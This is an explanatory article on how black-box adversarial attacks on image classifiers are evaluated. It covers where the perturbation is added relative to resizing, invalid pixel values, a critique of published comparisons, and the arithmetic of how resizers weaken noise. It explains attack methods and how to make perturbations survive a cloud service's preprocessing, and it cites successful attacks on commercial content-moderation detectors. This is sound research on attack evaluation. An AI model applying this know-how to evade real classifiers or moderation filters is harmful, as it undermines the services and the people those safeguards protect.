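# Fair comparison of black-box image attacks: input size, valid pixels and full-resolution images

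## What happens to an image between the attacker and the model?

An image classifier is a program that takes a picture and returns a label, such as "tiger cat" or "bus". Most current classifiers are neural networks, and a change too small for a person to notice can make a network return the wrong label. Researchers call the altered picture an adversarial example, the change a perturbation, and the method that finds it an attack. *Decision-Based Adversarial Attacks* (Brendel, Rauber and Bethge, 2017) gives the example of VGG-19, a well-known network that might label a photograph "tiger cat" but switch to "bus" after a slight change to the pixel values.

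A white-box attacker has the network's weights and can calculate whether to raise or lower each pixel value. A black-box attacker can only send images and see the model's outputs, like any paying customer of a commercial service such as Google Cloud Vision. *SoK* (Suya, Suri and colleagues, 2023) surveyed 164 black-box attacks on image classifiers. A paper that proposes a new attack usually compares it with older ones and reports that it succeeds on more images or needs fewer tries. Whether that result carries over to a real service depends partly on where the test adds the perturbation, because a service processes each image before the network receives it.

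### Measuring an attack

Andriushchenko, Croce and colleagues (2019), in *Square Attack*, define an adversarial example by three conditions. Write x for the original picture as a list of d numbers between 0 and 1, y for its correct label and x̂ for the altered picture. Then x̂ is an adversarial example if

arg max_k f_k(x̂) ≠ y, ‖x̂ − x‖_p ≤ ε, and x̂ ∈ [0,1]^d,

where f_k is the score that the classifier f gives to class k. In words, the top-scoring class is wrong, the change stays within a limit ε, and every value stays in the range that a picture can have. An untargeted attack accepts any wrong label. A targeted attack has to produce one particular wrong label, which is harder.

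The p in the second condition specifies which norm measures the change, δ = x̂ − x. The L-infinity norm is the largest change to any single value, max |δ_i|. The L2 norm is the Euclidean length of the whole change, √(Σ δ_i²). Most of these tests run on ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. For ImageNet, Andriushchenko and colleagues set the limits at 0.05 for L-infinity and 5 for L2. A picture of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 values, three colours for each pixel. The L-infinity limit allows every value to change by up to 12 of the 255 steps in an ordinary image file. The L2 limit allows all the values to change by a little over 3 steps each, or 25 values to jump from black to full brightness if the rest stay the same.

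A query is one picture sent to the target, and the query budget is the maximum number of queries for each attacked image. Andriushchenko and colleagues call 10,000 queries the standard budget. *Simple Black-box Adversarial Attacks* (Guo, Gardner and colleagues, 2019) gives Google's price as $1.50 per 1,000 queries, so using the full budget would have cost $15 per image.

The success rate is the share of attacked images that the classifier gets wrong within the budget and the perturbation limit. Guo and colleagues attacked only images that the classifier had labelled correctly to begin with, since its own mistakes would otherwise inflate the rate. Average query counts can mislead because they usually cover only the successes. In an L2 test by Andriushchenko and colleagues on the network Inception v3, a variant of Guo's attack averaged 651 queries and Square Attack averaged 1,100, but the variant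 failed on 35.5% of the images, against 7.1% for Square Attack. On the images that every attack in the test fooled, the variant averaged 647 queries and Square Attack averaged 352.

Black-box attacks also differ in what the attacker gets back. A score-based attack uses the classifier's probabilities or scores, so the attacker can tell whether a change helped even when the label stays the same. A decision-based or hard-label attack uses only the predicted label. In a transfer attack, the attacker computes the adversarial example on their own network, called a surrogate, and sends it to the target in the hope that the same change fools both.

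Researchers disagree on these categories. Brendel and colleagues separate transfer attacks from decision-based ones because the attacker needs training data to build the surrogate, while Chen, Jordan and Wainwright (2019), in *HopSkipJumpAttack*, count transfer as a type of decision-based attack. Suya and colleagues add intermediate cases, including services that return scores for only the top few classes and hybrid attacks that combine a surrogate with queries.

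### From file to label

A square photograph with 896 pixels on each side has a red, a green and a blue value for each pixel, making 2,408,448 whole numbers from 0 to 255. Saving it as a PNG file preserves these numbers exactly. JPEG compression only approximates them and may discard part of a faint perturbation, as *Do Not Overestimate Black-box Attacks* (Wu, Rowlands and Wahlström, 2022) points out.

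The user uploads the file, and the service decodes it back into an array of 896 by 896 pixels. The network needs an array of one fixed size, here 224 by 224, so the service shrinks the picture by a factor of 4 in each direction, replacing each 4-by-4 block of source pixels with a single pixel. The resizing method determines how many of the 16 source pixels affect the result. Nearest-neighbour resizing keeps only one. Plain bilinear interpolation, with the usual alignment of the two grids, averages the four in the middle of the block. Resizing with anti-aliasing uses every pixel in the block.

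With any of these methods, each new pixel is a weighted sum of old ones, so Sitawarin, Tramèr and Carlini (2022), in *Preprocessors Matter!*, write resizing as multiplication by a matrix. The matrix has far fewer rows than columns, so many different large images shrink to the same small one. An attacker who changes only pixels that don't affect the resized image will learn nothing from the resulting queries.

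The small array holds 150,528 values, a sixteenth of the original number. The service divides each value by 255 to scale it to between 0 and 1, then passes the array to the network, which computes a probability for every class. Depending on the service, the user receives all the probabilities or only the top label.

Real preprocessing involves more steps than a direct shrink from 896 to 224 pixels. For one common version of the network ResNet-50, the documentation of PyTorch, a programming library for neural networks, specifies a resize to 256 pixels, a crop to the central 224, a rescaling to the range 0 to 1, and then normalization, which subtracts a fixed average from each colour and divides by a fixed spread. The crop would remove about 23% of the area of the 896-pixel photograph. According to another PyTorch page, there is "no standard way" to preprocess an image for its ready-made models.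 *Rethinking Image-Scaling Attacks* notes that some scaling is hard to avoid because real photographs come in many sizes.

One formula covers all these variants. Let t stand for the preprocessing (decoding, resizing, cropping and rescaling of values) and f for the model. The service is then

S(x) = f(t(x)),

where x is the system input, the image file at its own resolution, and t(x) is the model input, the fixed-size array that the network receives. Normalization fits most easily inside f, since Andriushchenko and colleagues, for example, define their classifier on values between 0 and 1. The letter S can mislead. Sitawarin and colleagues use it for the whole service in their conference slides, but in their paper, as in that of Chen and colleagues, it stands for the attacker's loss, a number that measures how close an attack is to success.

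### Two places to add the perturbation

A tester can add the perturbation to the file or to the array.

| | At the system input | At the model input |
|---|---|---|
| What the classifier computes | f(t(x + δ)) | f(t(x) + δ′) |
| When the perturbation enters | before preprocessing | after preprocessing |
| Values to choose, for the 896-pixel photograph | 2,408,448 | 150,528 |
| Values allowed | whole numbers from 0 to 255 | any decimal number, unless the tester adds a check |
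| Who can do it | anyone who can upload a file | someone who runs the network on their own machine |

Papers describe the order of perturbation and preprocessing differently, and it is easy to get it backwards. A test at the model input perturbs the image after preprocessing. A real attacker perturbs it before preprocessing, because the service preprocesses the file after receiving it. Wu and colleagues use "before" and "after" in this sense. In Chen and colleagues' test, the attack begins after resizing, although they mention only that they rescale ImageNet images to 224 by 224, which reads like routine data preparation.

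Testing an attack at the model input is a sensible way to study the network alone. If the test stands in for an attack on a service, it has to match the threat model, which states what the attacker knows, may send, receives back and wants to achieve. Sitawarin and colleagues, for instance, let their attacker send any image and read its label, up to a query limit, but grant no other knowledge of the system. Under such a threat model, a test at the model input can give the attacker up to three informational advantages, all of which Wu and colleagues name in arguing that many published tests are unfair. The attacker knows the model's input size (224 by 224 in the example), which the service need not reveal. The attacker can also send invalid pixel values, such as −0.03 or 1.2 on the scale from 0 to 1, which no image file holds. Finally, the attacker works on the small resized image, which has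 a sixteenth as many values to search, and no resizer weakens or discards the changes.

An attacker may correctly guess that the model's input size is 224 and still have to get every change through the service's resizer.

It isn't always clear whether a pixel value is valid. An ordinary image file can't store 127.75, but a service can produce that value by averaging four pixels of 127, 128, 128 and 128 if its resizer keeps fractions. A value below 0 isn't ambiguous in this way, because averaging valid pixels can't produce one.

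### Four attacks

The experiments that bear on these advantages repeatedly use three score-based attacks, SimBA, Square Attack and Bandits, and one decision-based attack, HopSkipJump. On ImageNet, their inventors tested them mainly at the model input. Chen and colleagues state the rescaled image size for HopSkipJump. *Prior Convictions* (Ilyas, Engstrom and Mądry, 2018), which introduced Bandits, gives 268,203 input values for Inception v3, which matches the network's input size of 299 × 299 × 3. Wu and colleagues class SimBA and Square Attack as attacks on the model input, though Guo and colleagues also ran SimBA against Google Cloud Vision.

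SimBA (Simple Black-box Attack) picks a random direction from a fixed set, such as one colour of one pixel or one cosine wave across the picture, and adds a small step along it. If the probability of the correct class does not fall, it subtracts the step instead, and if that also fails, it drops the direction. It never reuses a direction, and all the directions are at right angles to each other, so T steps of size ε produce an L2 change of at most ε√T. At the inventors' step size of 0.2, it takes at least 625 steps to reach an L2 change of 5. *Revisiting Adversarial Perception Attacks and Defense Methods on Autonomous Driving Systems* (2025) still describes this old, simple method as a strong baseline.

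The L-infinity version of Square Attack first covers the image with vertical stripes one pixel wide and shifts each colour channel in a stripe up or down by the maximum allowed change. It then picks a square at a random position, shifts each colour channel in it to the upper or lower limit, and clips the result to the valid range. It keeps the change only if the correct class's score falls relative to the highest score among the other classes. The squares shrink on a schedule, starting at 50 pixels wide for a 224-pixel image.

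Bandits keeps a running estimate of the gradient, the direction in which changing the pixels raises the classifier's error fastest. At each step, it tries two variations of the estimate in a pair of queries, corrects the estimate towards the better one and moves the image a step along it. It saves queries by carrying the estimate over from step to step and by using one number for each tile of neighbouring pixels, since nearby pixels tend to have similar gradients. The pseudocode in Ilyas and colleagues' paper has no step that clips pixel values to the valid range.

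HopSkipJump starts from an image that the classifier already gets wrong, such as the original blended with noise, and uses a binary search towards the original to find the boundary where the label flips. There it sends a batch of random variations and uses only their labels to work out which direction leads deeper into the wrong class. It takes a step in that direction, searches back towards the original and repeats the process, clipping to the valid range by default. The HopSkipJump paper mainly reports how close the attack gets to the original for a given number of queries. On ImageNet, the median L2 distance fell from 9.75 after 1,000 queries to 0.84 after 20,000, while a targeted attack reached only 10.95 after 20,000.

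## Who says published comparisons are unfair, and on what evidence?

The complaint that published comparisons are unfair comes mainly from three researchers at the University of Exeter, Han Wu, Sareh Rowlands and Johan Wahlström. They first posted their paper in 2022 and have revised it since. The July 2024 version, *Distributed Black-box Attack*, is mostly about speeding up attacks on online services, and the complaint takes up part of the introduction and one experiment. The complaint became the main subject of the version they presented in 2025 at a workshop of ICLR, a large machine-learning conference. Wu (2024) repeats it in a doctoral thesis, writing in the abstract that earlier research "obtained unfair advantages". The thesis and the versions of the paper come from the same project, so they count as one piece of evidence.

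Wu and colleagues claim that published success rates are too high. Papers report that attacks succeed on over 95% of images with fewer than 1,000 queries, but Wu and colleagues say the same attacks do significantly worse against a cloud service (a classifier that runs on a company's servers and answers requests over the internet). They also claim that the attacks they criticize outperformed others by using information that a black-box attacker doesn't have. Evidence for the first claim doesn't establish the second, because an attack could lose half its success rate on a real service and still rank first.

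### The accused attacks

The July 2024 version cites six papers. Two are from 2018 and have Andrew Ilyas as first author. One introduced Bandits, and the other introduced an earlier gradient-estimating attack for use when queries are scarce or the service returns only a few labels. The version also cites the SimBA and Square Attack papers and two papers from 2019. Brunner and colleagues' *Guessing Smart* steers the random sampling of a decision-based attack towards more promising directions, and Moon and colleagues' *Parsimonious Black-Box Adversarial Attacks* treats the attack as a search over combinations of pixel changes.

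Wu and colleagues allege mistakes in image encoding and preprocessing. On encoding, they object that testers pass the perturbed array straight to the network, which skips the rounding and possible JPEG losses of a saved file. They also object that the Bandits attack may send out-of-range values while it estimates gradients. On preprocessing, they object that some papers perturb the image after resizing it.

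The abstracts of the July 2024 version and the thesis say that earlier research applied the perturbation *before* encoding and preprocessing, which reverses the actual order. The body of the paper states the resizing complaint correctly.

The July 2024 version cites all six papers together and ties a specific fault only to Bandits. The faults can't all apply equally. Square Attack is open to the complaint about resizing, but not the one about out-of-range values, because it clips its changes to the valid range. "Mistake" is also too strong a word when a researcher only wanted to study the network itself.

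### Why the mistakes are easy to make

Two features of ordinary research code make these mistakes easy to overlook. The first is that programs process images in batches, and all the images in a batch must have the same shape. ImageNet photographs come in many sizes, so a typical program resizes them to fit the network as it loads them. The attack code then receives the resized images, which gives the attacker the model's input size without anyone deciding to do so.

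The second is that the model accepts negative or fractional pixel values. It multiplies and adds whatever numbers it receives, so an array containing −0.03 still produces a list of probabilities, and the tester gets no error or warning that the image could not be uploaded.

Researchers have a financial reason to keep using local models, which run on their own machines. Wu and colleagues say only that local tests are faster and less costly, but Guo and colleagues report a Google price of $1.50 per 1,000 queries. At that price, an attack on 1,000 images with 1,000 queries each would cost $1,500. Comparing three attacks could cost $4,500, or $45,000 with the budget of 10,000 queries per image that Andriushchenko and colleagues call standard. These are upper limits, since an attack stops sending queries for an image once it succeeds.

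Slow responses are another obstacle. Wu and colleagues say that a cloud service typically takes 0.5 to 2 seconds to answer one query, while a local model on a graphics processor answers more than 100 queries per second. A million queries sent one after another would therefore take 6 to 23 days online and less than three hours locally.

Sending many queries at once can shorten the wait, because a large service spreads requests over several machines. Wu and colleagues measured this by sending up to 20 queries together:

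| Service | One query alone | Average per query, 20 sent together |
|---|---|---|
| Google Cloud Vision | 447 ms | 56 ms |
| Imagga | 1,688 ms | 1,099 ms |
| DeepAPI | 539 ms | 84 ms |

The gain was large for Google and for DeepAPI, the researchers' own service, but small for Imagga, a commercial image-recognition service. Sending queries in parallel doesn't lower the cost when a service charges for each query.

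A researcher testing an attack locally can save the altered picture as a file, decode it, resize it and pass it to the network without paying for a cloud service. These steps take some extra computing time, but neither cost nor time explains why local tests skip them.

### The experiment

Wu and colleagues built DeepAPI, an image classification service with openly available code, to test attacks on the whole path from file to label. It offers three networks, VGG16, ResNet50 and Inception v3, and can return probabilities or only labels. They ran it on Microsoft's Azure cloud for the experiments. According to the README for wuhanstudio's *Deep API*, published from the account that hosts the researchers' code, anyone can also run the service on their own computer.

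Wu and colleagues attacked 1,000 ImageNet images, one from each class, with SimBA, Square Attack and Bandits. They allowed 1,000 queries per image and an L-infinity change of 0.05, and ran each attack against a local model and against DeepAPI. The local attacks changed the resized image, while the attacks on DeepAPI changed the image at its original resolution, which the service then resized.

SimBA succeeded on about 5% of the images in both tests. Square Attack succeeded less often on DeepAPI and needed more queries, which Wu and colleagues attribute to the larger number of values it had to search. Bandits' success rate was "significantly lower" on DeepAPI. Wu and colleagues explain that bilinear resizing ignores many source pixels, which makes the gradient hard to estimate.

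The 5% for SimBA is the only success rate that Wu and colleagues state in their text. They write that the success rates of Square Attack and Bandits fell, but show the size of those falls only in charts. The README for wuhanstudio's *Adversarial Classification*, the repository with the attack scripts, lists no success rates.

The scale of the experiment is also in some doubt. Wu and colleagues used only 100 images in a later test of parallel queries, because their DeepAPI experiments took 120 hours for that many and could take over 50 days for 1,000. They don't explain how they completed the first comparison with 1,000 images, though parallel queries would have shortened it. The number of images matters for an attack that succeeds 5% of the time, which would succeed on about 50 images out of 1,000 but only about 5 out of 100.

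### How much the experiment can show

The DeepAPI test differs from the local one in several ways at once. The attack can alter a different number of values, and the perturbed image is resized, forced into the valid range and rounded to whole numbers. It may also be compressed as a JPEG. The sample program in the README for wuhanstudio's *Deep API* saves each image as a JPEG before sending it, and if the attack scripts did the same, compression weakened the perturbation in every query. An attacker can avoid that loss by sending PNG files if the service accepts them.

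Any of these changes could lower a success rate. Wu and colleagues plausibly attribute the drop to a larger search space for Square Attack and ignored pixels for Bandits, but their experiment doesn't separate these effects from those of rounding, clipping or compression. It supports the claim that the changes together hurt two attacks, but doesn't show how much of the loss relates to knowing the input size and how much to sending invalid values.

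The attacks' settings may also affect the comparison. Square Attack follows a schedule for the size of its squares and Bandits groups pixels into tiles, but Wu and colleagues don't describe retuning either attack for larger images. In a test on a single image, the original Bandits failed to find an adversarial example within 1,000 queries, while their modified version, which averages a batch of gradient estimates before each step, succeeded. One image is weak evidence, but the result suggests that Bandits lost on DeepAPI partly because of settings that an attacker could change.

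SimBA's nearly unchanged success rate is weak reassurance, because a rate of 5% has little room to fall. A drop from 50 successes to 40 would be a loss of one fifth, and it could easily come from the attack's random choices. The average query count also has little room to rise. If 95% of the attacks fail and use all 1,000 queries, the average is at least 950 on the local model and can rise by no more than 50 on DeepAPI.

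The conditions of the test go a long way towards explaining the low rate. SimBA, as Wu and colleagues describe it, changes one value at a time and needs at least one query for each change. With 1,000 queries it can alter at most 1,000 of the 150,528 values in a 224-by-224 picture, or less than 0.7%. If each change stays within 0.05, the L2 length of the whole perturbation is at most

0.05 × √1,000 ≈ 1.6.

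Square Attack's opening stripes can shift every value by 0.05 in a single query, which gives an L2 length of about 19 before clipping. The two perturbations count as equally large under the L-infinity limit.

In Andriushchenko and colleagues' L2 test, a variant of SimBA succeeded on 64.5% of the images, with an L2 limit of 5 and up to 10,000 queries. That rate isn't directly comparable with the 5%, because the network and the variant were different. But both tests took place at the model input, so skipped preprocessing doesn't explain any of the gap. The choice of norm, limit and query budget can severely lower a success rate by itself.

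Or the 5% may have been mostly images that the network only just classified correctly. Almost any disturbance, whether from SimBA, random noise or JPEG compression, would push such an image into the wrong class, so the rate would stay about the same on both sides. Running the test with random noise in place of the attack would show whether this happened.

### A test on one service

Researchers know which network is behind DeepAPI, so they can compare it with and without the preprocessing. Nobody outside Google can do that with Google Cloud Vision. But the result depends on preprocessing that Wu and colleagues chose. Their explanation for Bandits relies on a resizer that skips pixels, and a service that uses anti-aliasing skips none. In the July 2024 version, Google Cloud Vision and Imagga appear only in the timing measurements, and all the success rates come from DeepAPI.

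ImageNet also limits how far the result extends. Many of its photographs are about 500 by 375 pixels, so they have less than four times as many values as a 224-by-224 array. A 12-megapixel phone photograph has about 240 times as many. If the larger search space is the main cause of Square Attack's drop in performance, the DeepAPI test may understate the drop for ordinary phone photographs.

Wu and colleagues say that, to their knowledge, theirs is the first study of online black-box attacks against cloud services, but several earlier papers had already reported such attacks. Guo and colleagues had run SimBA, one of the criticized attacks, against Google Cloud Vision. Li, Ji and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Versus Cloud-based Detectors*, attacked image detectors from Amazon, Microsoft, Google, Baidu and Alibaba. On detectors for material such as violence and pornography, their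 attacks based on image processing succeeded about 100% of the time, and those that first divided the picture into meaningful regions succeeded over 90%.

*Practical Black-box Attacks on Deep Neural Networks* (2018) reports a similar result for content-moderation models from Clarifai, an image-recognition company. A gradient-estimation attack succeeded on 95.2% of the images, with about 200 queries and roughly a minute per image. The researchers chose the images themselves, so this isn't a success rate for images in general.

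These results show that attacks on commercial services can often succeed, which weakens any broad conclusion that black-box attacks fail outside the laboratory, but they don't show that tests at the model input predict those successes. The services, images and attacks differ from those in the DeepAPI experiment, and none of these results compares an attack on a real service with the same attack on the same network at the model input. Wu and colleagues made that comparison, so their experiment remains useful despite its faults.

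### Did the order of the attacks change?

Wu and colleagues don't report that the ranking of the three attacks changed, and their written results don't show whether it did. If Square Attack led on the local model and Bandits lost more on DeepAPI, Square Attack stayed ahead and its lead widened. If Bandits led on the local model, the two may have swapped places. SimBA could have moved up from last place only if one of the other two fell below about 5%.

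Even a confirmed swap would leave part of the second claim untested. An advantage can explain why an accused attack beat its rivals only if the rivals lacked it or benefited less from it. Many published comparisons are between accused attacks. For example, Andriushchenko and colleagues compared Square Attack with a variant of SimBA at the model input, so both attacks worked on the small image. Such a comparison can overstate both success rates and still rank the attacks correctly.

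A tester could separate the causes with 18 runs. These would cover three attacks under three treatments of the pixel values: none, clipping alone, and clipping and saving as a file. Saving without clipping is not a fourth treatment, because saving a file clips the values anyway. The tester would run each combination twice, once with the perturbation added before resizing and once with it added after. At 100 queries per second and 1,000 queries for each of 1,000 images, the 18 runs would take about 50 hours on a local machine, plus the time for saving and resizing the images.

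## What does an attack gain by knowing the model's input size?

An attack that works on the resized array has fewer values to search, and each change reaches the network at full strength. Wu and colleagues noted that such tests are common, and *Making targeted black-box evasion attacks effective and efficient* (2019) had already pointed out that earlier work on black-box attacks typically left preprocessing out of the attacked service.

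Knowing the model's input size helps an attack less than working at that size does. An attacker who knows that the network takes 224 by 224 pixels could shrink the photograph and upload the small version, which a service that only resizes would leave unchanged. If the attacker must upload the full 896-pixel photograph instead, how much this knowledge helps depends on the resizer and on the shape of the changes.

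### How many values are there to search?

A square colour picture with w pixels on each side holds 3w² values, so the 896-pixel photograph holds 2,408,448 values. This is 16 times as many as a 224-pixel input, which holds 150,528, and about 9 times as many as Inception v3's 299-pixel input, which holds 268,203.

The pixel version of SimBA tests one value at a time, so a full pass through the 224-pixel array takes at least 150,528 queries, or 15 times the usual budget of 10,000. A full pass through the photograph takes at least 2.4 million. SimBA runs out of queries long before it finishes a pass at either size, so the larger image hurts it mainly because each change has less effect.

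Other attacks change many values in each query, so the number of values alone is a poor guide to how much they gain from knowing the input size. The network still receives only 150,528 numbers, and many of the photograph's 2.4 million values affect those numbers in the same way.

### What does shrinking do to random noise?

Suppose an attacker adds an independent random amount to every pixel value of the photograph, with an average of zero and a typical size (standard deviation) of σ. The resizer computes each new pixel as a weighted sum of old ones, with weights w₁, w₂ and so on that add up to 1. The noise left in the new pixel then has a typical size of

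σ × √(w₁² + w₂² + …).

When the picture shrinks by a factor of 4 in each direction, the three simplest resizers give:

- **Nearest-neighbour** reads 1 pixel in 16 and gives it a weight of 1, so the noise keeps its full size, σ.
- **Plain bilinear** reads 4 pixels in 16 with a weight of 1/4 each, which leaves σ × √(4/16) = σ/2.
- **Averaging the whole block** gives all 16 pixels a weight of 1/16, which leaves σ × √(16/256) = σ/4.

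The noise shrinks because positive and negative amounts partly cancel, and more of them cancel when the resizer averages more pixels.

The figure of one half for plain bilinear depends on the shrink factor. *A Unified Theory of Image Scaling* (Shocher, 2026) gives a formula for centred grids in which a shrink by a whole number a places new pixel n at position an + (a − 1)/2 in the old picture. With a = 4, this is midway between two old pixels in each direction, so four pixels share the weight equally. With a = 3, it is exactly on an old pixel, which takes all the weight. *On the Detection of Image-Scaling Attacks in Machine Learning* (2023) notes that the image library OpenCV and the neural-network library TensorFlow are effectively nearest-neighbour resizers at odd whole-number factors. A 672-pixel photograph shrunk to 224 would therefore keep all of its noise, while an 896-pixel one would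 lose half. If the 896-pixel photograph is instead resized to 256 pixels, as PyTorch documents for one ResNet-50, the factor is 3.5 and 62.5% of the noise survives.

Shrinking in stages also changes the result. Shocher points out that halving an image twice generally doesn't match shrinking it by 4 once. With plain bilinear resizing, for example, a single shrink by 4 uses four pixels of each 4-by-4 block, while two halvings average all 16, because each halving averages 2-by-2 groups. An app that halves a photograph before a service halves it again would therefore cut the noise to a quarter.

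### Do unread pixels spoil an attack?

Wu and colleagues' explanation for why Bandits fails depends on skipped pixels having zero gradient. Plain bilinear resizing that shrinks the photograph by 4 in each dimension skips 12 of every 16 pixels, or 1,806,336 of the photograph's values. With anti-aliasing, the gradients of these pixels aren't generally zero. If the resizer averages each 4×4 block, every original pixel gets a sixteenth of the new pixel's gradient.

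It is less clear that unread pixels caused the failure. Some attacks add noise of equal size to every pixel and measure how the score changes. Nearest-neighbour resizing ignores 15 pixels in 16, but it keeps the noise on the remaining one at full strength, so the score changes as much as it would in a test at the model input. An L-infinity limit doesn't penalize changes to the ignored pixels either. Averaging each block of 16 pixels uses all of them but cuts the noise to a quarter. By this arithmetic, anti-aliasing should hurt a noise-based attack more than the plain bilinear resizing that Wu and colleagues blame.

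The way Bandits scales its noise may also matter. In Wu and colleagues' pseudocode, each random value has a variance of 1/d, where d is the number of values, so the whole perturbation keeps about the same length. With 16 times as many values, the noise in each is a quarter as large. Plain bilinear resizing then halves the noise, so the network receives an eighth of what it would in a test at the model input. A tester can undo the first reduction by enlarging the test steps.

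Unread pixels can help an attacker who knows which pixels the resizer reads. In an image-scaling attack, the attacker alters only the pixels that are read, so the picture looks ordinary at full size but turns into a different one when the service shrinks it. *On the Detection of Image-Scaling Attacks in Machine Learning* states that the attacker needs to know only the scaling algorithm and the target size. The attacks in *Downscaling Attack and Defense* (2020) set all four pixels that bilinear resizing reads for each output pixel to the same value, so their exact weights don't matter.

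### What do image libraries do by default?

*Wolf in Sheep's Clothing* (2017), which introduced an early image-scaling attack, covers the deep-learning frameworks Caffe, TensorFlow and Torch, and reports that most frameworks used bilinear interpolation by default. *Downscaling Attack and Defense* likewise describes the four-pixel form as a common default. Both accounts are old, and defaults can change between library versions.

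The name of a resizing method doesn't fully specify how it shrinks a picture. *Real World Robustness from Systematic Noise* (2021) lists a bilinear method for both OpenCV and Pillow, another common image library, but the two shrink pictures differently. According to Shocher, Pillow uses a wider window of pixels as the shrink factor grows, and so do PyTorch and JAX, a library for numerical computing, in their anti-aliased modes. OpenCV keeps a fixed window for its bicubic and Lanczos methods, and has a separate area method that averages over the region each new pixel covers.

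For a shrink by 4, a widened bilinear window reads 8 by 8 pixels, with the largest weights in the middle. The formula above then gives these results:

| Resizer | Old pixels read for each new one | Noise left, independent for each pixel | Noise left, one random shift for each 4-by-4 block |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nearest-neighbour | 1 | 100% | 100% |
| Bilinear, fixed window | 4 | 50% | 100% |
| Bicubic, fixed window | 16 | 64–72% | 100% |
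| Average of the block | 16 | 25% | 100% |
| Bilinear, widened window | 64 | 16% | 59% |

Resizing described as "bilinear" can therefore keep half the noise or only a sixth. Fixed-window bicubic reads all 16 pixels of the block, and none of them has a zero gradient at this factor. It still passes more noise than plain bilinear, because it gives most of the weight to the middle four pixels and negative weights to some of the others. The range in the table covers two common versions of the bicubic curve.

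The last column shows what an attacker gains by knowing that the model's input size is 224. If every pixel in a 4-by-4 block changes by the same amount, four of the five resizers preserve the whole change. With these resizers, an attacker who aligns the blocks with the resizer's grid has only 150,528 values to choose and loses no strength, just as in a test at the model input. The fifth resizer uses a widened window that mixes neighbouring blocks, so the attacker recovers only part of the loss.

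### Single pixels and large squares

SimBA's single-pixel changes and Square Attack's large blocks are at opposite ends of this scale. Each resized pixel is a weighted sum of original pixels, with weights that add up to 1. The average effect of changing one original pixel is therefore about the number of resized pixels divided by the number of original ones, whichever resizer is used. For the 896-pixel photograph, that is a sixteenth. Nearest-neighbour resizing passes on one single-pixel change in 16 in full and discards the rest, while averaging passes on a sixteenth of every change.

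By a rough calculation, SimBA is only about a twentieth as effective on the photograph as at the model input. The calculation assumes that changing a pixel the resizer reads takes 1.5 queries on average, because the first direction SimBA tries is right half the time, and that an unread pixel wastes two. At the model input, 1,000 queries then produce about 667 changes at full strength. On the photograph with plain bilinear resizing, they produce about 133 useful changes at a quarter of the strength, equivalent to 33 full-strength changes. If the resizer averages the block instead, the equivalent is 42.

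A one-pixel change loses less strength on a typical ImageNet photograph of 500 by 375 pixels, keeping about 27% on average. Even this loss is hard to reconcile with SimBA's nearly unchanged success rate in Wu and colleagues' test, unless the few successes were on images that the network only just classified correctly.

Square Attack, by Andriushchenko and colleagues, sets the size of its squares as a share of the image area. It starts at 5%, which gives squares 50 pixels wide in a 224-pixel image, 67 in a 299-pixel image and 200 in an 896-pixel photograph. Over the full run, it halves the area eight times, so the last squares are about 3 pixels wide at 224 and 13 at 896. Shrinking the photograph by a factor of 4 makes its squares nearly the same size as those used at 224 and blurs only their edges. The photograph has 16 times as many positions for the first square, but moving a 200-pixel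 square by one pixel barely changes the resized image.

Squares have an advantage even without a resizer. Andriushchenko and colleagues tested this on ResNet-50 at the model input, comparing square updates to updates that changed the same number of randomly scattered pixels. When all the pixels in an update moved in the same direction within each colour channel, the attack needed an average of 73 queries with squares and 339 with scattered pixels. Shrinking the image should widen this gap, since it weakens scattered changes much more than solid blocks.

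The attack's opening stripes, which randomly shift pixel values up or down, are more fragile because they are one pixel wide whatever the size of the picture. A stripe doesn't vary from top to bottom, so only the resizer's averaging across columns weakens it. When the picture is shrunk by a factor of 4, plain bilinear resizing keeps 71% of the stripes' typical strength, block averaging keeps 50%, and widened bilinear keeps 41%. Making the stripes four pixels wide would prevent most of this loss, but the attacker has to know or guess the model's input size to choose that width.

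Weaker stripes probably hurt Square Attack more on some networks than on others. On VGG-16, its median was a single query, so the stripes alone fooled the network on at least half of the images. In the ResNet-50 test, replacing the stripes with a random start raised the average from 73 to 91 queries and the median from 11 to 26. That test had no resizer to weaken the random start, so the loss could be larger on a full-resolution photograph. Weaker stripes are at least as plausible a cause of Square Attack's drop on DeepAPI as the larger search space.

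### Searching at low resolution

An attacker can avoid much of the problem by searching for a small perturbation and enlarging it to fit the picture. The attack chooses a coarse grid of values z, enlarges it with an interpolation method I, and sends

x̂ = clip(x + I(z)).

If I is nearest-neighbour enlargement, each value in z becomes a uniform tile, as in Bandits. A 50-by-50 grid with three colour channels has 7,500 values, about a twentieth of the number in a 224-by-224 array. The attacker can enlarge the same 7,500 values to fit an 896-pixel photograph.

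Each tile then covers about 18 pixels of the photograph. After the service shrinks the picture, each tile covers about 4.5 pixels at an input size of 224 and 6 at 299. The attacker doesn't need to know the network's input size, as long as it is well above 50.

SimBA's cosine version gets a similar benefit from slow waves, which change little within a 4-by-4 block.

But a coarse grid can't produce fine patterns. Andriushchenko and colleagues found that convolutional networks, which scan a picture through small windows, are particularly sensitive to one-pixel stripes. A 50-by-50 grid can't produce these on a 224-pixel array. Knowing the input size lets an attacker choose the finest pattern that will survive resizing instead of settling for a coarser one.

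### Do recent attacks count this knowledge?

Researchers still use low-resolution search, but often only at the model input. *Consensus-based optimization for closed-box adversarial attacks and a connection to evolution strategies* (Roith, Bungert and Wacker, 2026; first posted in June 2025) tests an attack that keeps a group of candidate perturbations, usually 50. At each step, the attack computes an average weighted towards the best candidates, moves the group towards that average and adds random noise.

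On ResNet-50, with an L-infinity limit of 0.05 and 10,000 queries, the attack failed on 0.1% of the images and averaged 250 queries on the rest. An older gradient-estimating method that also searches at low resolution failed on 0.2% and averaged 1,044. Roith and colleagues also varied the grid resolution, using 50 images and VGG-16, but didn't vary the size of the image that the attack has to alter.

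They treat an ImageNet picture as an array of 224 by 224 pixels and let the attacker query the network on any valid array of that shape. They count the queries but don't account for the attacker's knowledge of the shape. Their comparison with SimBA's cosine version shows that the shape can be hard to change in existing code. They reran the published code on Inception v3 but not on ResNet-50 or VGG-16, because it didn't support those networks' input resolution.

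RIBA, an attack from September 2026 (Krone, Hoemann and Hallerbach, *Reinforcement Learning Inspired Black-box Adversarial Attacks for Computer Vision*), goes further by adjusting a setting to the input size. It trains a small network on the results of earlier queries to predict which perturbations will work, and uses these predictions to improve its next attempt without querying the target. It searches on a 32-by-32 grid, with 3,072 values, and enlarges the result. For the 299-pixel input of Inception v3, Krone and colleagues found that the attack worked better if they repeated the pattern to 64 by 64 before enlarging it, which adds no values to search. They say this is the only setting they tuned to the model, "or rather input size".

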